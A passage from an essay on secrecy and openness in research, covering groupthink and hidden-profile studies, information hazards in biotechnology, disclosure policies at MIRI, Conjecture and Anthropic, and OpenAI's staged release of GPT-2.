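Choi and Kim (1999) found some related evidence in companies. In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, they asked 108 employees in 30 teams how their team had handled a recent crisis. Teams that communicated more with outsiders and drew more on outside resources reported better results, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation for communication and use of resources inside the team was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. But the employees rated their own success, and many of the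 outside contacts may have provided help rather than criticism.

Choi and Kim also found that teams whose members felt united, morally right and hard to defeat reported doing better (a correlation of 0.47), even though these feelings are supposed symptoms of groupthink. They call this result tentative because they grouped these symptoms together only after a first analysis of the answers. Still, confidence could plausibly help a team carry out a decision even if it does not help the team choose well.

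Two studies of historical decisions give insulation more weight. McCauley (1989) reexamined Janis's cases and found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, similarity among members, and a leader who promotes one option. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historians' accounts of ten decisions, using a standard set of descriptions of group behavior. They found that excessive agreement was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to cohesion. Their measure combined insulation with the other faults, so it cannot show how much insulation alone mattered.

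### Why case studies support the model better

Janis and many later researchers chose decisions they already knew had failed and then looked for symptoms of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller explain that this favours the model because people who know a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the group made it badly. An author who looks only at failures also cannot tell whether successful groups had the same symptoms. They may have, since pressure to agree and belief in the chosen plan are common in groups of all kinds.

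Esser and Lindoerfer studied the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and found 88 statements relevant to groupthink, with twice as many supporting it as contradicting it. They acknowledged that they had no comparison group and that any theory of poor decision-making might fit the same statements. Researchers have also repeatedly studied the same few cases, so there are fewer independent tests of groupthink than publications about it.

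Comparisons that include successful decisions give more mixed results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises and found that decisions with more procedural defects had worse outcomes for the United States. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that a bad process leads to a bad result, but does not show that isolation caused the bad process. In another case study, the jury in the drug trial of the car maker John DeLorean met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but did not show it, apparently because it worked through the evidence methodically.

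The laboratory experiments are also limited, because students who have just met and will soon go home have no careers, rivalries or years of work at stake. The experiments could therefore miss a process that takes months to develop in a weapons programme or an AI company. Their failure to confirm the model is limited evidence against it, but the case studies are still not good evidence for it. Isolation may well harm a team's judgement, but the direct support for this is one student study with mixed results and a set of cases that researchers chose mostly because they had ended badly.

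### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have much better evidence for a different weakness of groups. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best to anyone who saw all the information, and 83 percent of the groups chose that candidate when every member received all of it.

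In another version, Stasser and Titus divided the best candidate's strengths among the four members, so that each saw only a few of the strengths but all of the weaknesses. Together the members still had every fact and could have pooled them by talking, but only 24 percent of these groups chose the best candidate. The groups spent much of the discussion on what every member already knew.

Part of the reason is simple probability. Suppose that each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact that he or she knows. If only one member knows a fact, it comes up 30 percent of the time. If all n members know it, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

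1 − 0.7ⁿ

Suppose each member who knows a fact has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning it in discussion. The chance that someone mentions a fact everyone knows is then 76 percent in a group of four and 94 percent in a group of eight, while a fact known to only one member stays at 30 percent. Larger groups therefore favor shared facts even more. This model leaves out social factors that probably add to the effect, such as the reassurance people get when others confirm what they say.

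*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that all members had than of the information only one member had, by two standard deviations, a very large difference for psychology. Groups whose crucial facts were split among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone knew everything. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

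This is a stronger reason to worry about secret projects than groupthink, because many experiments have produced a consistent result. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain, because experimenters design these tasks so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer. In ordinary work, the facts that only one person knows will often support the same conclusion as the other facts, and overlooking them then does little damage.

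The finding matters most for compartmentalised projects, where managers tell people only what they need to know for their task. Compartments limit what a spy or a careless employee can give away, but they do so by deliberately keeping facts unshared. The students in the experiments were free to say what they knew, whereas an engineer in a compartmentalised project may not be allowed to, and may not know that a colleague needs the information.

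The physicist Richard Feynman described such a case in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. During the Second World War, workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for. Some of the officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, but did not know that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water, because water slows down the neutrons. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, noticed that the plant was handling uranium in solution. Feynman inspected the plant and found that the storage plans could have led to a nuclear accident. The army then let him explain the physics to the people running the plant.

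The army removed the danger by telling more people inside the project, without telling the public anything. The research on unshared information likewise supports sharing among the people making a decision, who should have the relevant facts between them and be free to discuss them. Even this limited sharing makes secrets harder to keep, because each additional person who understands the whole project can reveal more than someone who knows only a part of it.

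### Does secrecy corrode a programme over time?

Janis studied particular decisions, while the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader claim about secret programmes that last for decades. His essay "The Weapon of Openness" (1989) began with Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is a dictatorship's best weapon and that openness should be a democracy's. Kantrowitz accepted that openness strengthens adversaries by giving them useful information, but held that in the long run secrecy does a country more harm than good, even in military technology. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* summarises and discusses this thesis.

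Open research has ways of correcting itself that a secret programme lacks. If a laboratory publishes a method that doesn't work, a rival can show that it fails, and the funder finds out. In a secret programme, most people who know enough to criticise it also depend on it for their jobs, and managers can use classification to hide waste. If bad projects continue and good critics leave, the programme gets worse over time. A short project with an urgent goal, such as the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, could still succeed before the damage built up.

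Critics of this argument answer that long-lived secret agencies show no clear decline. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was founded in 1952. By the mid-1970s, after more than 20 years of secret work, it apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers that academic researchers published only around 1990. It is also not obvious that secret agencies and defence contractors did worse work in the 1980s than in the 1950s.

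One success doesn't show that secrecy did the NSA no harm. The agency might have done better with more outside criticism, and larger budgets could have hidden a decline. Outsiders also hear less about a secret agency's failures than about failures in open research, though they may miss many of its successes too.

The disagreement is partly about whether the cost of secrecy stays the same or grows. Suppose that secrecy brings a programme a yearly benefit b and has a yearly cost that starts at c and rises by g every year. After t years, the net benefit is

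b − c − g × t

This reaches zero when t = (b − c) / g. With invented values of 10 for b, 4 for c and 0.5 for g, secrecy stops being worthwhile after 12 years. If g is zero, secrecy remains worthwhile as long as b exceeds c. Kantrowitz's argument requires g to be clearly above zero, and the history of secret agencies doesn't establish that. It is more plausible that secrecy causes a roughly constant level of waste and uncorrected errors, which would count against a secret programme from its first year but might be worth accepting.

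### Outside criticism without publication

Even if Janis was right about isolation, a team can consult outside critics without publishing anything. He recommended that leaders invite outside experts to meetings and encourage them to challenge the group. He also wanted members to discuss the group's thinking with trusted associates, split into subgroups from time to time, and hold a "second-chance" meeting before settling on a plan. A team could do all of this under a confidentiality agreement.

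One of Janis's own examples of good judgement came from a group that worked in great secrecy. In October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and kept this from the public for six days while his advisers considered what to do. They worked in subgroups and consulted outside experts, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. They eventually settled on a naval blockade. McCauley found, however, that the same group had first agreed, quickly and with signs of groupthink, that a tough military response was needed. The members then corrected the weaknesses in their procedure without giving up secrecy.

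Groupthink is therefore a reason to seek outside criticism, but it is a reason to publish only when a team cannot get good enough criticism any other way. Horvitz's team, for instance, heard from advisers on both sides before it published.

Advocates of openness have reason to doubt that confidential critics are good enough. A team that selects its own critics can, perhaps without meaning to, choose people likely to approve. Even a team that wants tough criticism may not know whom to ask, for the same reason that firms did not know who could solve their problems. The team may also dismiss the criticism as "not invented here".

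Critics who have promised to keep quiet can do little if the group ignores them. Shortly before the Bay of Pigs landing, Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting with his advisers. Fulbright argued strongly against the invasion, but the group went ahead anyway. Fulbright could not take his case to the Senate floor or the newspapers without exposing the secret plan.

The same problem arose when the physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the US government, was criticised for testifying against a supersonic airliner that the administration wanted. The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* includes a defence of advisers in his position. On this view, full-time officials who want to fight a policy should resign first, but silencing advisers leaves the country worse informed when it makes decisions.

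Turner and colleagues also warn that calling in outside experts can strengthen groupthink if the group feels that the experts threaten its image. By the same reasoning, public criticism could make a team more defensive than private criticism, because more people see the team's mistakes. The researchers didn't test this in their experiments, but it gives some reason to let critics speak to a team privately before they go public.

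One arrangement between a private adviser and full publication would be for someone other than the team to choose the critics, give them confidential access to the details, and guarantee their right to publish their conclusions. Outside evaluators at AI companies may or may not have that right. This arrangement could satisfy part of what Kantrowitz wanted, since he defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". Citizens deciding whether to allow a programme need to know that it exists, what it is for and how it could go wrong, but they seldom need instructions for copying the technology.

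The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise distinguishes openness about an AI project's goals and safety techniques from openness about its source code and science. A project could let outsiders examine its plans and precautions while keeping its code private. The outsiders would still have to trust some of the team's claims, because a safety plan can look sound to anyone who hasn't seen the system it is meant to control. None of the laboratory studies Esser reviewed compared independent critics with critics chosen by the group, or compared either with publication.

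## The case for withholding dangerous knowledge

Advocates of withholding can accept most of what innovation researchers and psychologists have found about closed teams. Few of them claim that secrecy improves research. They argue that some knowledge is dangerous enough to justify slower research and more mistakes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some true technical knowledge would allow a small number of people to cause extreme harm.
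2. When the possible harm is extreme, a few people who misuse the knowledge can outweigh many who use it well.
3. For some of these harms, nobody has an adequate defence or could develop one in time.
4. Someone who publishes the knowledge cannot take it back, while someone who withholds it can still publish later.
5. Withholding the knowledge prevents or delays its misuse.

Advocates of withholding argue that people who have dangerous knowledge, or good reason to think they do, should keep it back until they can release it safely. They often leave unstated the assumption that others won't soon discover the same thing. Withholding knowledge that rivals would rediscover within a month protects hardly anyone.

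### Irreversibility and defence

In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff uses DeepNude, a program that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, as an example of a release that its makers could not reverse. The developers stopped offering it shortly after its release, but people could still use it through various websites. And when several laboratories make the same discovery, the one least worried about it can release it even if the others would withhold it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

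The value of being able to publish later can be put in numbers. Suppose a laboratory thinks a finding is 90 percent likely to be harmless, in which case publishing it is worth 10 units, and 10 percent likely to be dangerous, in which case publishing it costs 200. (All of these figures are invented.) If the laboratory publishes at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

If it never publishes, the value is zero. Now suppose it could learn within a year whether the finding is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit of publishing from 10 to 7. Waiting and publishing only a harmless finding would have an expected value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is better than either alternative. Publishing at once would be best only if the possible cost were below 27.

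The advantage of waiting disappears if the laboratory learns nothing in the meantime, because it then faces the same choice with a smaller benefit. Delay can also do permanent harm if patients die while a treatment is held up.

Irreversibility can't carry the argument alone, because it is equally true of harmless publications. A description of a software flaw stays public forever, but it stops mattering once nearly everyone has installed the patch. The claim that no adequate defence exists therefore carries the most weight. Suppose that each reader brings an average benefit b and has a probability p of causing harm H, and that defences prevent a share d of that harm. Publication then does more good than harm if

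b > p × H × (1 − d)

With b at 1, p at 1 in 10,000, and no defence, publication is worthwhile if H is below 10,000. If defences stop 99 percent of the harm, H can be as high as 1,000,000. But d is also very hard to estimate, because it depends on what defences people could invent, including people who have not yet heard of the problem.

### Details, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His long catalogue includes minor hazards, such as learning how a film ends. He also sorted hazards by the way the information reaches people, and three of these categories matter most for dual-use knowledge:

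- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a nuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once one country had shown that a nuclear bomb was possible, others knew that the effort could succeed.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially effective line of attack, even if the information is already public. An attacker has countless options to search through, and defenders who openly concentrate on their worst weakness shorten the search.

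Horvitz's altered protein designs were a data hazard, while the news that such designs could pass screening was an idea hazard.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses three cases. It does not sort them by Bostrom's categories, but they show why details, ideas and attention need different handling.

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. At their request, the journal let them leave out the genetic sequence because no treatment existed. This kept the details from attackers, but it also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all. Lewis and colleagues thought that at least limited disclosure might have been better, since even states had struggled to spread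 such toxins widely and the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe.

Leaving out details would have done much less in the mousepox case, because the general result was itself a hazard. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox resist its vaccine too. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another group might otherwise make a similar change without realising the danger. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Two other researchers at the same institution replied that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. When the idea itself is hazardous, the best time to decide is before the experiment,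 and Lewis and colleagues recommend assessing risks then.

The third case shows how a late attempt at secrecy can attract attention. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals in the laboratory. A US advisory board only later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Anyone who followed the international argument that resulted could see which research worried the experts. Lewis and colleagues warn that such disputes publicise the hazard and reward people who want notoriety. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

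When dangerous information is already public, researchers can do little except avoid advertising it. Even a warning can be harmful. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological weapons programme.

In the influenza case, a pandemic could also start naturally. The World Health Organization had counted 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1 and 454 deaths by early 2018. Health officials who monitor the virus in birds would benefit from knowing which mutations make it more contagious. Withholding that information could hinder an attacker, but it could also leave people less prepared for a natural pandemic.

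Lewis and colleagues add that the right decision depends on who the likely attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers probably already know anything that is easy to discover, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. Publishing even an easy discovery can be risky when attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have made it themselves. A finding is also more dangerous if it supplies the hardest missing step than if several other steps remain unsolved.

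### How AI organisations have withheld research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, studies how to make smarter-than-human AI systems act as people intend, a problem known as alignment. MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

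MIRI worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for a result, which guarantees a certain accuracy but does not make computers any faster. Researchers relied on probability theory, however, to develop machine learning systems that can classify photographs. MIRI wrote that it should share its research as widely as possible if its insights resembled interval arithmetic. If they resembled probability theory, sharing them might speed up dangerous AI, and MIRI did not think it could tell the difference in advance.

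MIRI also thought that expecting to publish inhibited its staff. Some avoided whole lines of thought because they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Critics of closed groups would predict nearly the opposite, though this evidence rests on the researchers' own impressions. MIRI added that its early ideas took a long time to explain and were too confused to be much use to others.

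MIRI expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, reduce feedback from outsiders, and leave other safety researchers with less to build on. It also acknowledged that releasing a result late leaves others less time to use it and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. Still, it expected its research to go significantly faster overall.

Two years later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default.

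Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since the project was ambitious and might have failed just as badly in public. But the faster progress MIRI had hoped for did not lead to success, and outsiders could not examine the theory to help explain why. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, speaking personally, called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had produced essentially nothing. The same employee thought many ideas from MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which published much of its work, had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

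MIRI has since changed its priorities. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that technical research was unlikely to succeed in time and that MIRI would focus on persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) repeated these priorities in its communications strategy that May. Bourgon called candid communication about the risks a good default, but did not say whether MIRI still withheld technical results by default.

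Conjecture, an AI alignment company founded in London in 2022, published its internal policy on information hazards that year. The policy divided information into secret, which was restricted to named individuals, private, which was restricted to a defined group, and public. The company feared that its own research might produce ideas that would speed up the development of more powerful AI. The secret category is stricter than not publishing, because it can keep useful facts from colleagues as well as outsiders.

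Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to accelerate progress, though it did publish safety research. It had also held back the first version of Claude, trained in 2022, until the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

Anthropic has sold a series of more capable models since then. Competitors can see what the models do, even though customers cannot see how the company trained them. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic has withheld much of the data while revealing the idea that such capabilities are possible. Outsiders cannot easily establish how strictly Anthropic or Conjecture still followed its policy in 2026, because successfully withheld research leaves little public evidence.

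### Forbidden knowledge in machine learning

MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic were mostly worried about speeding up AI in general, while Hagendorff was more concerned with particular applications that people could misuse immediately. He calls knowledge "forbidden" if it is too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share, and argues that machine learning researchers should recognise this category, as researchers in nuclear physics, synthetic biology and computer security already do. He sets aside religious prohibitions and knowledge that people could gain only by unethical methods, and bases his argument on the harm that would follow if the knowledge became public.

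Hagendorff assumes that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. As machine learning tools become easier to use, more of these people can do so, and digital copies cost almost nothing to make. Hagendorff argues that certain machine learning results, unlike most software flaws, may have no patch, and that researchers should then withhold them or not do the research at all.

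One of Hagendorff's examples is a 2018 study in which Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang used photographs of faces to predict people's sexual orientation. People whom such software exposes to a hostile government or family cannot change their faces as they could update vulnerable software. Kosinski and Wang replied that secrecy would have denied people the chance to take precautions and lawmakers the chance to protect them. Hagendorff considers their hope for a tolerant society naive, but he also recommends new rules against discrimination. Such rules could offer some protection, but not to people persecuted by their own government, so whether victims have a defence may depend on where they live.

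Some of his evidence is weaker. He suggests that society might have avoided harms such as election rigging if psychologists had not published ways of inferring personality from people's online behaviour. He cites research showing that personalised advertisements can get more clicks, but this does not show that they changed an election.

Hagendorff also answers the common objection that somebody else will do the research anyway. He points out that this is only a possibility, and that restraint can spread by example. As evidence that it spreads, he cites studies of solar panels and sustainable diets, among other things. But households that copy their neighbours' solar panels are not competing with them, so it isn't clear that AI laboratories would copy a rival's restraint. Since 2019, ordinary consumer products have made it easy to produce the convincing fake text and images that worried him.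 He had expected that withholding would often only buy time, and wanted societies to prepare for the technology as well.

Despite the word "forbidden," he would restrict only specific applications of machine learning. He thinks restrictions on foundational research are misguided because that research has countless uses. He also argues that intelligence agencies should not hide the existence of dangerous methods from the public, since elected representatives need to know about the methods to decide whether they are legitimate.

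### Objections and replies

The botulinum case supports the objection that secrecy slows protective work. Advocates of withholding can reply that they would still tell people who can build defences, and that they argue for secrecy only where no adequate defence exists. However, the new toxin seemed to have no defence until other laboratories tested it. A researcher who keeps a hazard secret because nobody can stop it also makes it less likely that anyone will discover a way to stop it. The reply therefore works only if the researcher tells enough capable people, who may be hard to identify.

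Critics also suspect the motives of those who withhold. Bostrom himself warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that secrecy leads to corruption. Hagendorff admits that researchers can use a claim of danger as marketing. Such claims may still be true, but these concerns are a good reason for someone with nothing to gain to check them.

The hardest objection to answer is that a vague danger can justify withholding almost anything. MIRI treated many insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and its own example, probability theory, shows how much such a rule could restrict. Someone in the seventeenth century who foresaw the danger of thinking machines and applied the rule consistently would have withheld the theory, and the loss to science and insurance would have far exceeded the gain to AI safety.

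Lewis and colleagues offer a stricter test based on how much a finding adds to what is already widely available, who could use it, and what the worst realistic outcome would be. They still regard uncertainty as a reason for caution in most cases, because underestimating a severe hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That argument is persuasive if the worst outcome is a pandemic, but much less so if the worst outcome is modest and the finding could save lives. People who withhold a result should at least be able to name a plausible route to serious harm and something they expect to learn by waiting, because they gain little from a delay if they learn nothing during it.

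Bostrom catalogued information hazards without arguing for general secrecy. He wrote that the best response is often to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers too and society may invest too little in knowledge, even accounting for all the risks. He also suggested that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry might itself be an information hazard, because scholars who allow convenient exceptions to the norm of seeking and reporting the truth may lead others to excuse worse ones.

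## The case for sharing with some people and not others

Advocates of selective access think researchers can usually choose what to release, to whom and when, rather than telling everyone or nobody. They think these choices should help defenders more than attackers. Horvitz's team took this approach when it told DNA companies about the gap in their screening and published its paper only after the gap was fixed.

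Selective sharing depends on a difference between defenders and attackers. Choosing who receives the information helps if somebody can tell the two groups apart. Choosing what to share helps if defenders need different information from attackers, and choosing when to share it helps if defenders use their head start.

### What companies reveal and what they keep

Companies have long made similar choices for commercial reasons. Management researchers have studied this among firms that work on embedded Linux, the versions of the free Linux operating system that run inside devices such as network equipment and industrial machines. Linux's licence, the GPL, requires a firm that distributes a modified version to make the source code available to the recipients. LinuxDevices' *Munich/MIT Survey*, an article about one of these studies, explains that firms can still delay releasing the code until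 a device comes to market, sell it only to their customers, or put the software that controls their hardware in files that people can run but not easily read.

Henkel and Tins (2004) report in *Munich/MIT Survey* that they posted links to a questionnaire on websites and mailing lists for developers, and received 268 valid responses between November 2003 and March 2004. They asked respondents to estimate what share of their organisation's code it revealed, counting only code that would be useful to others.

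| Where the respondents worked | Average share revealed | Median share | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies specialising in embedded Linux | 57.5% | 60% | 39 |
| Makers of devices and components | 45.5% | 31.5% | 86 |
| Universities and hobbyists | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Joachim Henkel called this practice "selective revealing". His paper *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) concludes that firms revealed about half their code on average, protected the rest, and received informal help with development from other firms. *Patterns of Free Revealing*, which uses the same survey, puts the average at 49 percent.

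Among respondents at the software companies, 42 percent agreed that the code their company typically revealed was important for its competitive position. About 63 percent said their company revealed code because other developers would fix bugs and publish the fixes. But 55 percent rated the risk that competitors would use or learn from the code as an important or very important reason to keep code secret.

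The figure of one half is only a rough estimate. Respondents chose to take part, about half of them came from a single Linux website, and 72 company respondents did not estimate a share. The figure also mixes voluntary and compulsory publication, since about two-thirds of company respondents said their firm revealed code because the GPL required it. *The emergence of openness* (Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy, 2014) later found that component makers first revealed more because customers demanded it, and that some then learned it was good for business.

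These studies show that an organisation can share part of its knowledge, protect the rest and still get help from outsiders. They don't show that its choice of what to share would be good for public safety. A firm that reveals the wrong code loses sales to a competitor, so it has a strong reason to choose carefully, but if an AI company reveals a dangerous method, most of the harm falls on other people. If the company decides by commercial value, it might also keep a safety technique secret and publish a dangerous finding.

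### Ways of limiting access

In a staged release, a developer publishes a weaker version of a technology first, watches how people use it, and then decides whether to publish a stronger one. This works only if misuse of the weak version is visible and helps predict misuse of the strong one, and if nobody else publishes an equivalent of the strong version in the meantime.

Structured access usually works through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests and answers between a user's programs and the developer's computers. The developer can refuse requests or withdraw the system. These powers protect the public only if the developer can recognise harmful use and stop thieves from copying the system.

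Some researchers need the data or code itself. A custodian can check who they are and why they want it, then give them a copy on agreed conditions. They can do much more with a copy than through an API, but the custodian usually can't see what they do with it. This kind of vetted access therefore depends on the recipients' honesty and the security of their computers.

Developers can also release protective tools before the capability itself. They might publish software that detects machine-written text, wait for websites to install it, and then publish the model that writes the text. This requires a defence that works before the capability is public and does not reveal how to reproduce it.

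A simple model shows what a head start is worth. Suppose defenders need D months to build and install a defence once they learn of a danger, and attackers can use the capability L months after defenders learn of it. The public is then exposed for

max(0, D − L) months

If everyone learns at once and attackers can act immediately, L is zero and the public is exposed for D months. With a head start of six months, defenders can finish a four-month repair in time, but if the defence takes two years, the public is still exposed for 18 months. Every month defenders wait before starting work adds a month to D.

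### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-documented attempt at staged release in AI was OpenAI's with GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. When OpenAI gave it an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz.

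OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a paper, some of the code and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It said people might use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane used 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 to investigate this and two later attempts to control AI research. A senior member of OpenAI told him about sitting in an airport, generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good the model had become. People had already advised OpenAI not to release it before the November 2018 US elections.

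OpenAI's staff also had a symbolic purpose, which was to get AI researchers used to thinking about misuse before publishing. The staff expected later models to be more dangerous. When a Google blog post in January 2019 listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model, they decided to draw attention to the risks before other laboratories shaped how people discussed such models.

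| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
| May | 345 million parameters | Researchers in Seattle announced Grover, a similar model for writing fake news |
| June | | A student in Germany announced a copy, then decided not to publish it |
| August | 774 million parameters | Two Brown University students published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters |
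| September | | Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

Many AI researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Some said that the model used familiar methods and was only a modest improvement on existing ones, so withholding it would achieve little. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. Shevlane points out that this suspicion is hard to avoid, because a laboratory that calls its model new and dangerous is also claiming credit for a breakthrough.

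A more serious criticism was that researchers need to study a model to find defences against it. OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners with access to the larger versions, and its staff had to approve their projects. Rowan Zellers, at the University of Washington, said OpenAI had offered his group a demonstration of a smaller version, with no way to change how the model chose its words. His team decided this was too little for its research and built its own model, Grover, in less than two months.

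In tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team published programs for detecting its articles, along with the training code and the smaller versions of the generator. When researchers emailed Zellers to ask for the largest generator, he searched for their names online before giving it to them. He thought the detectors were a good enough defence for the time being. But the team had made the detectors by adapting the generators, and Shevlane raises the possibility that an attacker could work backwards from a detector to a generator.

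The student in Germany, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, described possible misuses to him in a call, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He decided against it after a researcher at MIRI argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that respecting OpenAI's caution would set a good precedent for more dangerous models. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

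The students at Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI did not give them access. They built their own version and put it online for anyone to download. On most tests of predicting text, it was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than its second largest. They initially reported using $500,000 worth of computing power, but Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could do the same for under $10,000.

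Google had supplied the computing power for free, as it had for Leahy and for Grover. Gokaslan thought Google wanted more researchers to publish work done on its chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. OpenAI's plan therefore depended on the cooperation of other laboratories and of companies that sold computing power, and those companies had commercial reasons to help people build large models.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that the machine-written disinformation it had feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. The senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to release it. The lack of visible misuse could mean that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, or that the people it worried about did not yet find the model useful. It is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, because equivalent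 models had already been available for two or three months.

### Whether other laboratories followed

Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 also affected what other companies published. Hugging Face, a strong supporter of open research, trained its own version of GPT-2 and said it would not release a bigger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but did not release the trained model. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters and did not share its weights.

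Companies could restrict what they share more easily than universities. They review papers before publication, can tell employees not to release something, and have lawyers and public relations staff who worry about scandals. Universities rarely have that kind of control over their researchers. AI researchers and managers who met in March 2019 could not agree on whether companies should check papers for possible malicious uses before publication.

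The companies' reasons for holding back are less clear. Shevlane could not interview the people behind several of these projects. The claims that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was worried about machine-written text come from the senior member of OpenAI, who had helped plan the experiment and had an interest in its success. Companies may also have kept models secret because the models were becoming valuable.

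Many of the AI researchers Shevlane interviewed still rejected the idea behind staged release. They said that governments should deal with misuse, that knowledge is nearly always good for the world, or that somebody else would publish anyway. GPT-2 seems to have made companies more cautious about releasing large language models, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded the field that researchers are responsible for how others use their work.

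### From staged release to vetted users

OpenAI released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API. This gave it more control, because people could use the model without downloading it, and GPT-3 was much more expensive to copy than GPT-2. OpenAI's staff could examine each application a developer wanted to build, and ask for changes or shut it down. They found misuse that they could not have observed on other people's computers. For example, users of a story-telling application produced sexual stories about children. Outside researchers could also study the model's behaviour without close contact with OpenAI's staff, so more of them did.

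Shevlane sees a weakness in this arrangement. A company that earns money from an application has a commercial reason not to close it down, even when it can.

The "trusted access" programmes that the Irish Times described in 2026 combine structured access with vetting. A mistake in vetting then does less harm than if the user had a copy, because the company may notice the misuse and close the account.

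The nonprofit that controls access to Wittmann and colleagues' data and code can give some readers the less hazardous tiers while withholding the most sensitive ones. The provision for declassifying material also matters, because details of a weakness become less useful to attackers as more companies install the patch. Because the nonprofit is separate from Microsoft, the team that made the discovery does not decide who may check its work. But a name, an affiliation and a stated purpose give limited protection against a qualified person who lies about their intentions.

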